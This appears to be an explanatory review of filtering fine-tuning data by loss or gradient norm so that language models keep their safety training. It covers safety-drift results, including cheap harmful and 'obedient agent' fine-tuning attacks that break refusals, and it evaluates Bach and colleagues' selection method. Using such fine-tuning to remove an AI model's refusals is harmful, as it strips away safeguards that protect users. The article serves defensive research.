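# Filtering training data by loss or gradient size to protect AI alignment, and what such filters discard

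## What loss and gradient filters measure

A loss or gradient filter selects training examples by a single number, either the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts an example, or the size of the gradient, which measures how far the example would move the model's weights. Researchers have long used these filters to clean data with wrong labels. More recently, they have proposed them to protect the safety training of language models, which later training easily damages.

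### Fine-tuning and safety drift

A large language model gets its general abilities from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Pre-training does not teach it to decline requests, so developers add a stage called alignment, which usually combines example answers with reinforcement learning on human ratings. This stage includes refusal training, in which developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar requests.

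*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) defines fine-tuning as training a model further on a smaller, tailored dataset. A company might fine-tune a chat model on its own support tickets. Each example pairs a prompt with a target, the answer the model should learn to give. Several vendors sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads a file of examples and gets a customised model without handling its weights.

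Safety drift is the loss of refusal and other trained safety behaviour during later fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made it a research topic with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received the worst grade.

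| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions), 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions), 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The attack in the top row cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five weight updates on Llama-2. The "obedient agent" examples contain no harmful text. In them, the model takes on a new name and promises obedience, or carries out innocent requests, always starting with the same cheerful opening. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers that nobody designed as attacks. Training on them did less damage than the attacks, but they matter more for filtering because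 a well-meaning customer could cause the same damage without noticing.

Most later work reports the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal H}\mathbf 1\big[\text{a judge rates the model's response to } x \text{ unsafe}\big],$$

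where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathcal H$ for the set of harmful requests. The judge is normally another language model. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate is close to this but stricter, since it counts only the worst grade, so their figures and later ASR figures are not directly comparable. A low ASR can also flatter a model. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes over Alpaca did not always raise the harmfulness rate further, and suspected that an overfitted model had simply become worse at answering anything, harmful requests included.

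The problem persists with newer training methods. Guo and colleagues took aligned models with an attack success rate (ASR) near 0% and, after training them on 100 harmless examples, measured rates as high as 85.7%. Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an instance of neural networks' general tendency to lose old skills while learning new ones. Other researchers blame a small group of examples whose gradients conflict with the safety training, overly aggressive training settings, or the geometry of the weights that encode refusal. The disagreement matters for filters because removing examples can only help much if some examples do far more damage than others.

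### Loss and gradient norm

For text, the loss of an example is the average negative log-probability per target token. If the prompt is $x$ and the target consists of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, then

$$L(x,y)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A model that gives every target token a probability of 1 has a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probabilities shrink toward zero. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) defines an example's loss as the sum over its tokens, which is just as legitimate as the average but ranks examples differently. A 200-token answer in which every token has probability 0.9 has an average loss of 0.105 and a summed loss of 21, while a one-token answer with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 either way. A filter that removes the examples with the highest summed loss would therefore discard the long, easy answer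 first.

The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training moves the weights against the gradient by a step proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, a small number that the developer sets:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x,y).$$

The gradient norm, $\|\nabla_\theta L(x,y)\|_2$, is the length of the gradient vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In plain gradient descent, a step on one example moves the weights a distance equal to the gradient norm times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00002, an example with a gradient norm of 10 moves the weights a distance of 0.0002. This relation is not exact for AdamW, the optimiser in most of the experiments on safety drift, because AdamW rescales the step separately for each weight. The norm does not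 measure the direction in which the weights move.

Loss and gradient norm usually rise together, and the last layer of the model is where to see why. For each possible next token $k$ the model computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the correct token is $y$, the loss on that token is

$$-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

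Differentiating the first term gives $-1$ for the correct token and 0 for every other token, and differentiating the second gives $p_k$. Their sum, the gradient at the logits, is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the target vector, which has a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) contains the same derivation in full.

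If a model choosing between two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, the loss is $-\ln 0.9=0.105$, the gradient with respect to the logits is $(-0.1,\ 0.1)$, and its norm is 0.14. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6, the gradient is $(-0.99,\ 0.99)$, and the norm is 1.40.

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Gradient norm at the logits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.14 |
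| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.40 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 1.41 |

The two columns rank the examples in the same order, so filtering out the top fifth by loss would remove the same examples as filtering out the top fifth by norm. However, the norm at the logits levels off at $\sqrt2$, while the loss keeps increasing.

Loss and gradient norm agree less closely with a vocabulary of realistic size. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6 however the remaining 0.99 is distributed. The gradient norm is 1.40 if the model puts all of that 0.99 on a single wrong token, but only 0.99 if it spreads it evenly over 50,000 tokens. At the same loss, the gradient is therefore larger when the model is confident in one wrong token than when it is unsure among many.

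Filters also measure the gradient's norm over all the weights, not at the logits. This full gradient is the sum of the logits' gradients with respect to the weights, each multiplied by its logit's entry in the error vector. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) shows that if the logits' gradients are roughly perpendicular to one another and similar in size across logits and examples, the full gradient's norm is approximately proportional to the length of the error vector. In the paper's image classifiers, the approximation became good after a few passes over the data. For text, an answer's gradient is an average over its tokens, whose gradients can partly cancel. Long answers should thus tend to have smaller norms than their individual tokens, while very short answers get little of that cancellation.

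### What a high loss can mean

Suppose a hospital pharmacy fine-tunes a chat model on its own questions and answers, and five of the pairs each have a loss of 4.6.

- One has a wrong target. Somebody typed a daily maximum of 40 grams of paracetamol instead of 4.
- One is correct but rare, an interaction between two drugs that appears twice in the whole file.
- One is correct but hard, a dose conversion in several steps that the model often gets wrong.
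- One is correct but in an unusual format: the answer is "No", where the model would have written a paragraph.
- One is behaviour that the model was trained to avoid, a helpful reply to someone who wants to forge a prescription.

The pharmacy should delete the typing error and the forgery, and it should almost certainly keep the drug interaction and the dose conversion. Whether it should keep the bare "No" depends on whether it wants bare answers. Nobody can tell from the number 4.6 which pair is which. All the evidence on these filters bears on whether a filter that uses only such a number does more good than harm.

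Researchers have studied each of the five. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) traces wrong labels to inexpert annotators, automatic collection from the web, and honest error in difficult fields such as medicine. Estimates of the share of wrong labels in the image collections it reviews run from about 8% to 38.5%, so in some data a high loss quite likely indicates a wrong label. Paul and colleagues looked at the images with the very highest scores and found wrong labels, but also untypical members of a class, odd angles and backgrounds, and pictures that were difficult for other reasons. In instruction data for language models, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes most large gradients to format mismatches like the bare "No". Refusal training is meant to produce the high loss on the forged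 prescription. Nguyen and colleagues base their defence on the expectation that an aligned model, shown a harmful request, gives a refusal more probability than a compliant answer.

*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a low target probability during language model fine-tuning "inherently ambiguous", because the model may not have learned the material yet, or the target may conflict with what it already knows. To separate confident disagreement from ignorance, the paper also uses the entropy of the prediction, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. This doesn't solve the pharmacy's problem, because a model can confidently disagree with a target and be right, as with the paracetamol, or wrong, as with the drug interaction.

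### Kinds of filter

A magnitude filter keeps or drops examples based only on their loss or gradient norm, while a content filter reads the text and flags what looks harmful. Qi and colleagues tried several content filters on the 100 harmful answers from one of their attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 21% of them, Google's Perspective 17%, the open-source Detoxify 27%, and GPT-4, with a detailed rubric, all 100. But none of these tools, including GPT-4, flagged the "obedient agent" examples, and Alpaca and Dolly contain almost nothing for a content filter to find. This is the main reason to look at an example's effect on the model instead of its wording.

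A direction filter drops examples whose gradients point the same way as those of known unsafe responses. To see how this differs from measuring size, consider one small training step on example $i$ and its effect on the loss of some unsafe response $u$. To a first approximation the change is

$$\Delta L_u\approx-\eta\,\|g_u\|\,\|g_i\|\cos\phi,$$

where $g_i$ and $g_u$ are the two gradients and $\phi$ is the angle between them. A magnitude filter uses only $\|g_i\|$. That does set a limit: Paul and colleagues prove that an example's influence on any other example in one step is at most a constant times its gradient norm. They add that the limit is loose, since an example with a large norm may contribute little once gradients cancel. If the cosine is zero, a large gradient leaves the unsafe response as improbable as it was, and if the cosine is negative, the step makes the response less probable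 still. The price of measuring the cosine is that somebody has to supply the unsafe responses, or some other safety test, to compare against. A magnitude filter needs only the fine-tuning data and the model.

Filters also differ in when they act. Some score the data once, before the main training run, and permanently discard examples that fail. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* used Paul and colleagues' scores this way, but kept the high-scoring examples and discarded the low-scoring ones, the reverse of what a safety filter does. Other filters, such as Bach and colleagues', score each batch with the current weights. If training goes over the data more than once, an example rejected for high loss can pass later, once the model has learned something related. Self-paced learning relies on this to start with easy examples and add harder ones over time.

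A gentler option is to keep every example but give some less weight. One loss that Wang and colleagues study is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the target token. It multiplies the usual gradient by $p$. At $p=0.9$, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit falls only from 0.10 to 0.09, but at $p=0.01$ it falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. This nearly deletes tokens to which the model gives a very low probability, although they can regain influence if their probability rises. Nguyen and colleagues instead weight whole examples by comparing the probability of the target with that of a stock refusal to the same prompt. Their method doesn't rely on magnitude alone, because the refusal adds outside knowledge of what unsafe behaviour looks like.

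Bach and colleagues hold that examples with large gradients do a disproportionate share of the damage to a model's refusals, and that training without them protects the model while only slightly reducing its performance on the new task. The opposing view, which grew out of work on image data, is that the rare examples from which a model has most to learn also have a high loss or a large gradient, so a filter discards them along with the errors. Direction filters, such as those in *GradShield* (2026) and *Follow the Gradient* (2026), detect harm from the direction of an example's gradient, which can't be determined from its size.

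## The case for dropping high-gradient examples to protect alignment

Mixing refusals into the new data can protect a model's alignment during fine-tuning, but someone has to write or choose those refusals each time the model learns a new task. Bach and colleagues wanted a method that needs only the new data. They asked which examples in an ordinary dataset weaken the model's alignment, and whether a developer could leave them out.

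Bach and colleagues suspect that examples produce large gradients when they push an aligned model back towards its pre-trained behaviour. Alignment changed that behaviour a great deal on some inputs and very little on others. A pre-trained model might follow a question with a single word or another question, whereas an aligned model replies in full, polite paragraphs. Training the aligned model on a bare "No" therefore produces a large gradient and undoes a little of the alignment. They hypothesise that such reversals also weaken refusals, even when the example has nothing to do with safety, and that examples with moderate gradients can teach the new task without much of this side effect.

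The weak point in this argument is the assumption that examples with large gradients reverse alignment. A rare drug interaction in a pharmacy's training data would also produce a large gradient, though it has nothing to do with alignment. Bach and colleagues still expected the link, based on research into how models revert toward their pre-trained state and how far their weights can move before refusals fail.

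### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call an aligned model elastic if further training on far less data than the alignment used can return it to something close to its pre-trained behaviour. They argue that this happens because pre-training uses vastly more text than alignment and so influences the model more strongly.

The formal version treats a language model as a compressor. A model that gives a text a high probability can encode it in few bits, so a low loss and a short code amount to the same thing. Now suppose one model of limited size has to compress three datasets together: a large one, $D_1$, for pre-training, a smaller one, $D_2$, for alignment, and a very small one, $D_3$, for later fine-tuning. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be the normalised compression rates on the first two, which rise as compression gets worse. As $D_3$ grows,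 both rise, but at very different speeds:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}\ll 1,\quad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\gg 1.$$

$\Theta$ means that the two sides are equal up to constant factors. If the pre-training data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the softer one stretches further. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness.

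The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. The theorem also describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once, while developers train on them one after another.

Ji and colleagues first tested for resistance, the tendency of a pre-trained model to stay as it is. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved successive snapshots of each. Training later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 when they trained the second snapshot on the first one's answers, and 0.202 when they trained the first on the second's. Some gaps are tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

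Their more surprising claim, about rebound, is that the more thoroughly a model has been aligned, the faster it loses that alignment. They trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, as one would expect if the models were returning to a resting point. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the safe answers with positive film reviews and the unsafe answers with negative ones. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

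In the rebound experiments, the later data directly opposed the earlier training. Bach and colleagues extend the idea to harmless data and to single examples. They suppose that in every dataset some examples trigger the return to pre-trained behavior and many don't, and that the two kinds can be distinguished by their gradient norms.

Later work gives elasticity mixed support. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also found that fine-tuning reverses earlier alignment, but they explain it differently. They split the effect of a fine-tuning step into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's own current predictions. In the simplest case the rebound force is

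$$-a\,P_{+}+(1-a)\,P_{-},$$

where $a$ is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, and $P_+$ and $P_-$ measure how narrowly it concentrates its probability among aligned and unaligned answers. When $a$ is close to 1 the force pushes alignment down, and when $a$ is close to 0 it pushes alignment up. A strongly misaligned model should therefore rebound as well, toward alignment. The amount of pre-training data doesn't appear in the formula at all, so a rebound need not be a pull toward pre-training in particular.

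*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested for elasticity and found none. The researchers took models whose pre-training had included various mixtures of text about AI, gave them the usual later training, and then trained them further on about 1.9 million harmless conversations. The models generally kept the level of misalignment they already had. Their pre-training was unusual, so the result may not carry over to ordinary chat models, but it shows that harmless fine-tuning doesn't always make a model revert.

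### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, studied how far a model's weights can move before it stops refusing. They took four open chat models, picked random directions in the space of weights, and measured the attack success rate $S$ at points along each line:

$$f(\alpha)=S(\theta+\alpha\,\hat d).$$

Peng and colleagues scaled the direction $\hat d$ in each layer to match the size of that layer's weights, so $\alpha=0.1$ changes the weights by a tenth of their norm. For small values of $\alpha$, the models kept refusing as before. Past a certain point, the attack success rate jumped almost like a step function. The paper calls the flat region around the original weights a safety basin. The models' general abilities had no such basin, as scores on questions about mathematics, history and policy were highest at the original weights and declined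 gradually in every direction.

Peng and colleagues measured the basin with a score called VISAGE, the average of 100 minus the attack success rate, in percent, over random changes with $\alpha$ between −0.5 and 0.5. A model with a wide and deep basin scores high. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, each pass over the data moved the model further from its starting point, until it left the basin and answered 95.4% of 520 harmful requests. When they added 100 safe examples to the same data, the model stayed in the basin and its attack success rate stayed near zero.

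Bach and colleagues conclude that a developer should keep the model inside its basin throughout training, and that long steps are dangerous because a single one may take the model outside it. They can't enforce this directly, because VISAGE is slow to compute and has no usable gradient for training to optimise. Instead, they use the gradient norm of each example as a warning, since it is quick to compute.

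This argument has a gap, because many short steps in the same direction add up to a long one. Peng and colleagues also mapped the basins along random directions, and training doesn't move at random. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that performance falls sharply in the worst directions, and that fine-tuning on adversarial data nearly follows them. They also prove that the size of the basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, adversarial or not, so keeping the total movement short offers some protection. *AsFT* (2025) adds that the basin is wider in some directions than in others, and that harmful updates are mostly perpendicular to the direction in which alignment moved the weights. This fits a model leaving the basin through a narrow side better than it fits alignment running in reverse.

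### The selection algorithm

For each batch, the method of Bach and colleagues has five steps:

1. Compute the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Keep the examples whose loss lies within one standard deviation of the batch mean, which usually leaves about 68% of them.
3. Compute the gradient norm of each remaining example.
4. Find the median of these norms.
5. Train on the examples whose norms are closest to the median, keeping 20% of the original batch.

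The loss step keeps about 22 of the 32 examples in a batch, and the gradient step keeps 6 of those, so the method discards at least 80% of every batch. Bach and colleagues describe it as filtering out high-gradient examples, but it also removes low-gradient examples, on the grounds that they teach the model very little. The loss step likewise removes examples with a very low loss, which they treat as already memorised, and examples with a very high loss, which they treat as outliers. They use the median of the gradient norms because a few enormous values would pull the mean upward.

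Whether the filter keeps an example depends partly on the rest of the batch. A bare "No" in a batch of long essays will probably have one of the highest gradient norms and be dropped, but in a batch made up mostly of one-word answers, its norm could be close to the median and the filter would keep it.

The extra computation makes training take about 1.5 times as long. On a single H100 GPU, one pass over the Dolly dataset with a 7-billion-parameter model took 21.6 minutes instead of 14.4. Computing exact gradient norms for single examples is slow because each example needs its own backward pass through the network. The loss step comes first partly to avoid about a third of those passes.

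### Three selections from Dolly

Before testing the full method, Bach and colleagues tested the hypothesis in a simpler experiment. They scored Dolly's examples once, using the aligned model before any fine-tuning, and formed three training sets of 3,000 examples each: those with the highest gradient norms, those closest to the median, and a random sample. They fine-tuned two models on each set for three passes with identical settings. They then gave each model 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, and Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify unsafe text, judged the responses.

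| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B, ASR | Qwen2.5-7B, VISAGE | LLaMA-3.1-8B, ASR | LLaMA-3.1-8B, VISAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (aligned model) | 2.1% | 78.5 | 3.2% | 67.7 |
| Highest gradients | 18.4% | 48.8 | 15.1% | 48.9 |
| Random | 12.7% | 57.0 | 9.8% | 52.8 |
| Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 65.5 | 4.9% | 59.3 |

All three sets contain the same number of examples, so the differences come from which examples the model saw. The high-gradient set contained much less text because its answers are mostly very short, which if anything should have reduced its effect. Both measures rank the three sets in the same order on both models. This is good evidence that the gradient norm predicts damage, at least within Dolly.

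The moderate examples still raised the attack success rate. Bach and colleagues give the increase as a factor of 1.5 to 2, which is right for LLaMA-3.1 but too low for Qwen2.5, where the rate nearly tripled from 2.1% to 5.8%.

They also tested whether high-gradient examples push a model back toward its pre-trained state, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two models' predicted probabilities differ. After high-gradient training, LLaMA-3.1 had a divergence of 0.51 from the pre-trained model and 0.14 from the aligned one. After moderate-gradient training, the figures were 0.68 and 0.06. So the high-gradient examples moved the model toward its pre-trained state and away from its aligned state, as elasticity predicts. The order was the same on Qwen2.5, but the models trained on the high-gradient and random sets differed by only 0.01 in their divergence from the pre-trained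 model.

Answer length and style could also explain this result. If pre-trained models answer tersely more often than aligned ones do, training on terse answers will make a model resemble its pre-trained version in those respects, whether or not its refusals change. The paper's tests of gradient direction are more relevant to this question, but they found only modest correlations.

### Four tasks in sequence

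In the main experiment, each model learned four tasks in turn: Dolly, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and reading comprehension (SQuAD v2). Bach and colleagues added a third, smaller model, Qwen3-4B. They trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the model's original weights fixed. The rates below are averages over the training stages and three runs with different random seeds, with standard deviations where reported.

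| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 36.7% ± 13.6 | 44.2% ± 22.5 | 16.6% ± 7.7 |
| Random selection | 31.1% ± 14.3 | 31.9% ± 23.3 | 11.8% ± 5.8 |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% ± 7.1 | 18.3% ± 17.3 | 6.0% ± 5.4 |
| Lowest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Bach and colleagues emphasise that their method cut the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 by a factor of 3.6 compared with training on all the data. A model trained on any fifth of the data will usually drift less, so random selection of the same size is a fairer comparison. The method reduced the rate by a factor of 3.0 on Qwen2.5, 1.7 on LLaMA-3.1 and 2.0 on Qwen3 compared with random selection. Random selection alone would have delivered 12.3 of the 25.9 points of improvement on LLaMA-3.1, 4.8 of 10.6 on Qwen3 and 5.6 of 26.5 on Qwen2.5. The choice of examples matters on all three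 models, but nearly half of the apparent benefit on LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen3 comes from training on less data.

The standard deviations are large. On LLaMA-3.1, the gap between random and moderate selection is 13.6 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of either. Bach and colleagues attribute most of the spread to differences between the four stages of training. That is plausible, since a model just trained on medical questions may be in a very different state from one just trained on Dolly. Their explanation also means the standard deviations don't measure how much the result would change if someone repeated the whole experiment.

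The additional tests are therefore important. On HarmBench, a collection with more varied attacks, LLaMA-3.1 had an attack success rate of 5.0% after moderate selection and 17.2% after random selection. When Bach and colleagues changed the order of the tasks, the same model's rates were 1.0% after moderate selection and 7.8% after random selection in one order, and 0.8% and 15.5% in another. With Alpaca in place of Dolly, Qwen2.5's rates were 10.4% and 19.0%. Counting the earlier results, moderate selection did better than random selection in all nine comparisons. The comparisons share models and data, so they are not independent, but chance is an unlikely explanation.

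Of the other methods that Bach and colleagues tried, O-LoRA came closest to moderate selection. It confines each new task to directions in weight space that earlier tasks didn't use, and it adds only about 3% to the training time. Its attack success rates were 16.5% on Qwen2.5, 23.3% on LLaMA-3.1 and 6.8% on Qwen3, and it nearly tied with moderate selection on the smallest model. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, did well on Qwen2.5 (17.4%) but barely helped LLaMA-3.1 (40.2%). Gradient clipping, which shortens large steps but keeps the examples, left Qwen2.5 at 31.2%. Average task accuracy under moderate selection matched full training on LLaMA-3.1 and exceeded it on the other two models.

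As the last row of the table shows, training on the fifth of examples with the lowest gradient norms was safer than training on those with moderate gradients for every model, but average task accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.9 points lower. Bach and colleagues recommend moderate gradients as the default and the lowest gradients where safety matters most. The result supports their claim that damage rises steadily with the size of the gradient. But the model usually already predicts examples with very small gradients well, so it learns the least from the safest data.

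Another result raises doubts about which step of the algorithm does the work. On Qwen3, Bach and colleagues varied the share of each batch that they kept:

| Share of batch kept | ASR on Qwen3-4B | Average task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.7% | 59.3% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 58.1% |
| 40% | 5.5% | 57.1% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 57.2% |

They take this as a sign that the method is robust. However, the loss step alone cuts the batch to about 68%, so when the method keeps 60%, the gradient step removes very little. The attack success rate was still only 6.6%, compared with 16.6% for training on everything. So on this model, much of the protection may come from removing examples with unusual losses, which takes far less compute than calculating gradient norms. A run with the loss step alone would show whether it does.

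### Influential examples and easy examples

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found that harmless examples differ greatly in how much damage they do. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless examples with unusually high estimated influence on the model, a quantity related to gradient size. For comparison, they trained it on 100 random examples and on whole datasets. The figures below are average grades on the test that Qi and colleagues used, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (worst).

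| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 high-influence examples | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The model's average grade before fine-tuning was 1.18, so 100 random examples had essentially no effect. Openly harmful data raised the average to 3.55, and the 100 high-influence examples did about as much damage. They also did far more damage than the full datasets they came from, which suggests that the other examples dilute their effect. This strongly supports the idea that a few harmless-looking examples are much more dangerous than the rest. The support for the filter that Bach and colleagues propose is weaker, because Guan and colleagues tested only the 100 most extreme examples out of many thousands. Their result is little evidence about the rest of the top fifth, and their measure of influence isn't identical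 to the gradient norm.

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, arrived at a similar rule while working on a different problem. They wanted to keep models from losing general abilities during fine-tuning when the original training data are no longer available. Instead of deleting examples, they multiply the loss of each one by a weight,

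$$w_i=\exp(-\ell_i/\tau),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss before fine-tuning begins and $\tau$ is the median of those losses. An example with a loss of zero gets a weight of 1, an example with the median loss gets 0.37, and an example with three times the median loss gets 0.05. The formula is the exact solution to a compromise between two aims: to put the most weight on examples with low losses, and to spread the weight as evenly as possible. Sanyal and colleagues compute the weights once and keep them fixed throughout training.

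They tested the method by training Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on 395,000 mathematics problems:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | Weighted fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, the new skill) | 24.49% | 63.38% | 62.55% |
| Commonsense reasoning | 57.23% | 55.07% | 57.59% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 49.59% | 45.59% | 49.31% |
| MBPP (programming) | 28.40% | 16.80% | 26.80% |

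The weighted model scored 0.8 points lower than the standard one on the new skill, mathematics, but kept most of the programming ability that the standard one lost. It averaged 5.4 points higher across the three tests of older abilities. The tradeoff was worse for image classifiers. A ResNet-50 network kept 76.1% accuracy on its original task, compared with 36.9% under standard fine-tuning, but reached only 86.3% on the new tasks, compared with 91.8%.

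Sanyal and colleagues measured general abilities, not refusals, so their experiments don't directly show that low-loss examples protect alignment. But they do suggest a simpler explanation for the results of Bach and colleagues. According to elasticity, fine-tuning pulls an aligned model back toward pre-training. In the experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, high-loss examples pulled pre-trained models away from their pre-training. Both findings make sense if the examples a model predicts worst move it furthest from its starting point, which for an aligned model includes its refusals. If so, a magnitude filter could protect refusals even if elasticity is wrong, but it would do so by limiting how much the model changes, and the model also has to change to learn new facts.

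## The case from noisy labels and self-paced learning

Researchers dropped high-loss examples long before anyone fine-tuned a chat model. Some wanted a model to learn easy examples before hard ones, and others wanted to keep wrong labels out of training. Their work includes theorems and many controlled experiments, which magnitude filters for language models mostly lack. But most of those experiments trained image classifiers from scratch, so how well their results apply to fine-tuning depends on how similar the two settings are.

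### Self-paced learning

*Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (Kumar, Packer and Koller, 2010) proposes training a model first on the examples it already predicts well and adding harder ones later. The aim is to keep the model from settling on a poor solution that further training doesn't improve. For example, suppose a model learns to recognise cars from photographs, but nobody has marked where the cars are. The model has to guess their positions while it learns, and bad early guesses can lead it to such a solution.

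Each example $i$ gets a switch $v_i$, which is 1 if the example is in training and 0 if it is out. Training chooses the switches together with the model's weights $\theta$. Leaving aside a penalty on large weights, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\;v\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\ell_i(\theta)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n v_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss of example $i$. Without the last term, the best solution would be to switch everything off. With it, each included example lowers the total by $\lambda$.

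Training alternates between setting the switches and updating the weights. While the weights stay fixed, example $i$ adds $\ell_i-\lambda$ to the total if it is included and 0 if it is left out. Including it lowers the total only if its loss is below $\lambda$, so the procedure keeps exactly those examples. It then trains the weights on them, recomputes the losses and sets the switches again.

With the best switches in place, each example contributes either $\ell_i-\lambda$ or 0, whichever is smaller. That equals $\min(\ell_i,\lambda)-\lambda$, and the sum over all examples is

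$$\sum_{i=1}^n \min\big(\ell_i(\theta),\lambda\big)-n\lambda.$$

The term $n\lambda$ doesn't depend on the model, so for a given $\lambda$, self-paced learning minimises the total loss with each example's loss capped at $\lambda$. Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015) showed this in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?* and also proved that the alternating steps never increase this capped total.

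Take five examples with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 1.1, 3.0 and 6.0, and set $\lambda=2$.

| Loss | Switch | Capped loss | Effect on the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | full gradient |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | full gradient |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | full gradient |
| 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 | none |
| 6.0 | 0 | 2.0 | none |

The capped losses add up to 5.8. The total would still be 5.8 if the loss on the last example rose from 6 to 60, or if the loss on the fourth fell from 3.0 to 2.1. The last two examples add a constant to the total that training minimises and nothing to the gradient. A developer therefore cannot tell from the total what the model failed to learn from them, and would have to track their uncapped losses separately.

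Meng and colleagues see this as the method's strength, because it limits how much an example with a badly wrong label can affect the model, however large its loss becomes. The same limit applies to a correct example with an equally large loss.

Self-paced learning raises its loss threshold until it admits every example, whereas a fixed threshold keeps out any example whose loss stays above it. Kumar and colleagues set the first threshold to include more than half of the examples, then multiplied it by 1.3 each round. If the threshold started at $\lambda=2$ and the losses didn't change, the example with a loss of 3.0 would enter in the third round and the one with a loss of 6.0 in the sixth.

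The original experiments are therefore evidence about the order of the examples, and they don't show that a model performs better without the hard ones. The gains were also uneven. One task was to recognise DNA sequences that bind to a given protein without knowing where in the sequence the binding pattern was. For one of the five proteins, self-paced learning reduced the test error from 35.4% to 30.8%, because the ordinary method kept getting stuck. For the other four, the error changed by 0.6 points or less.

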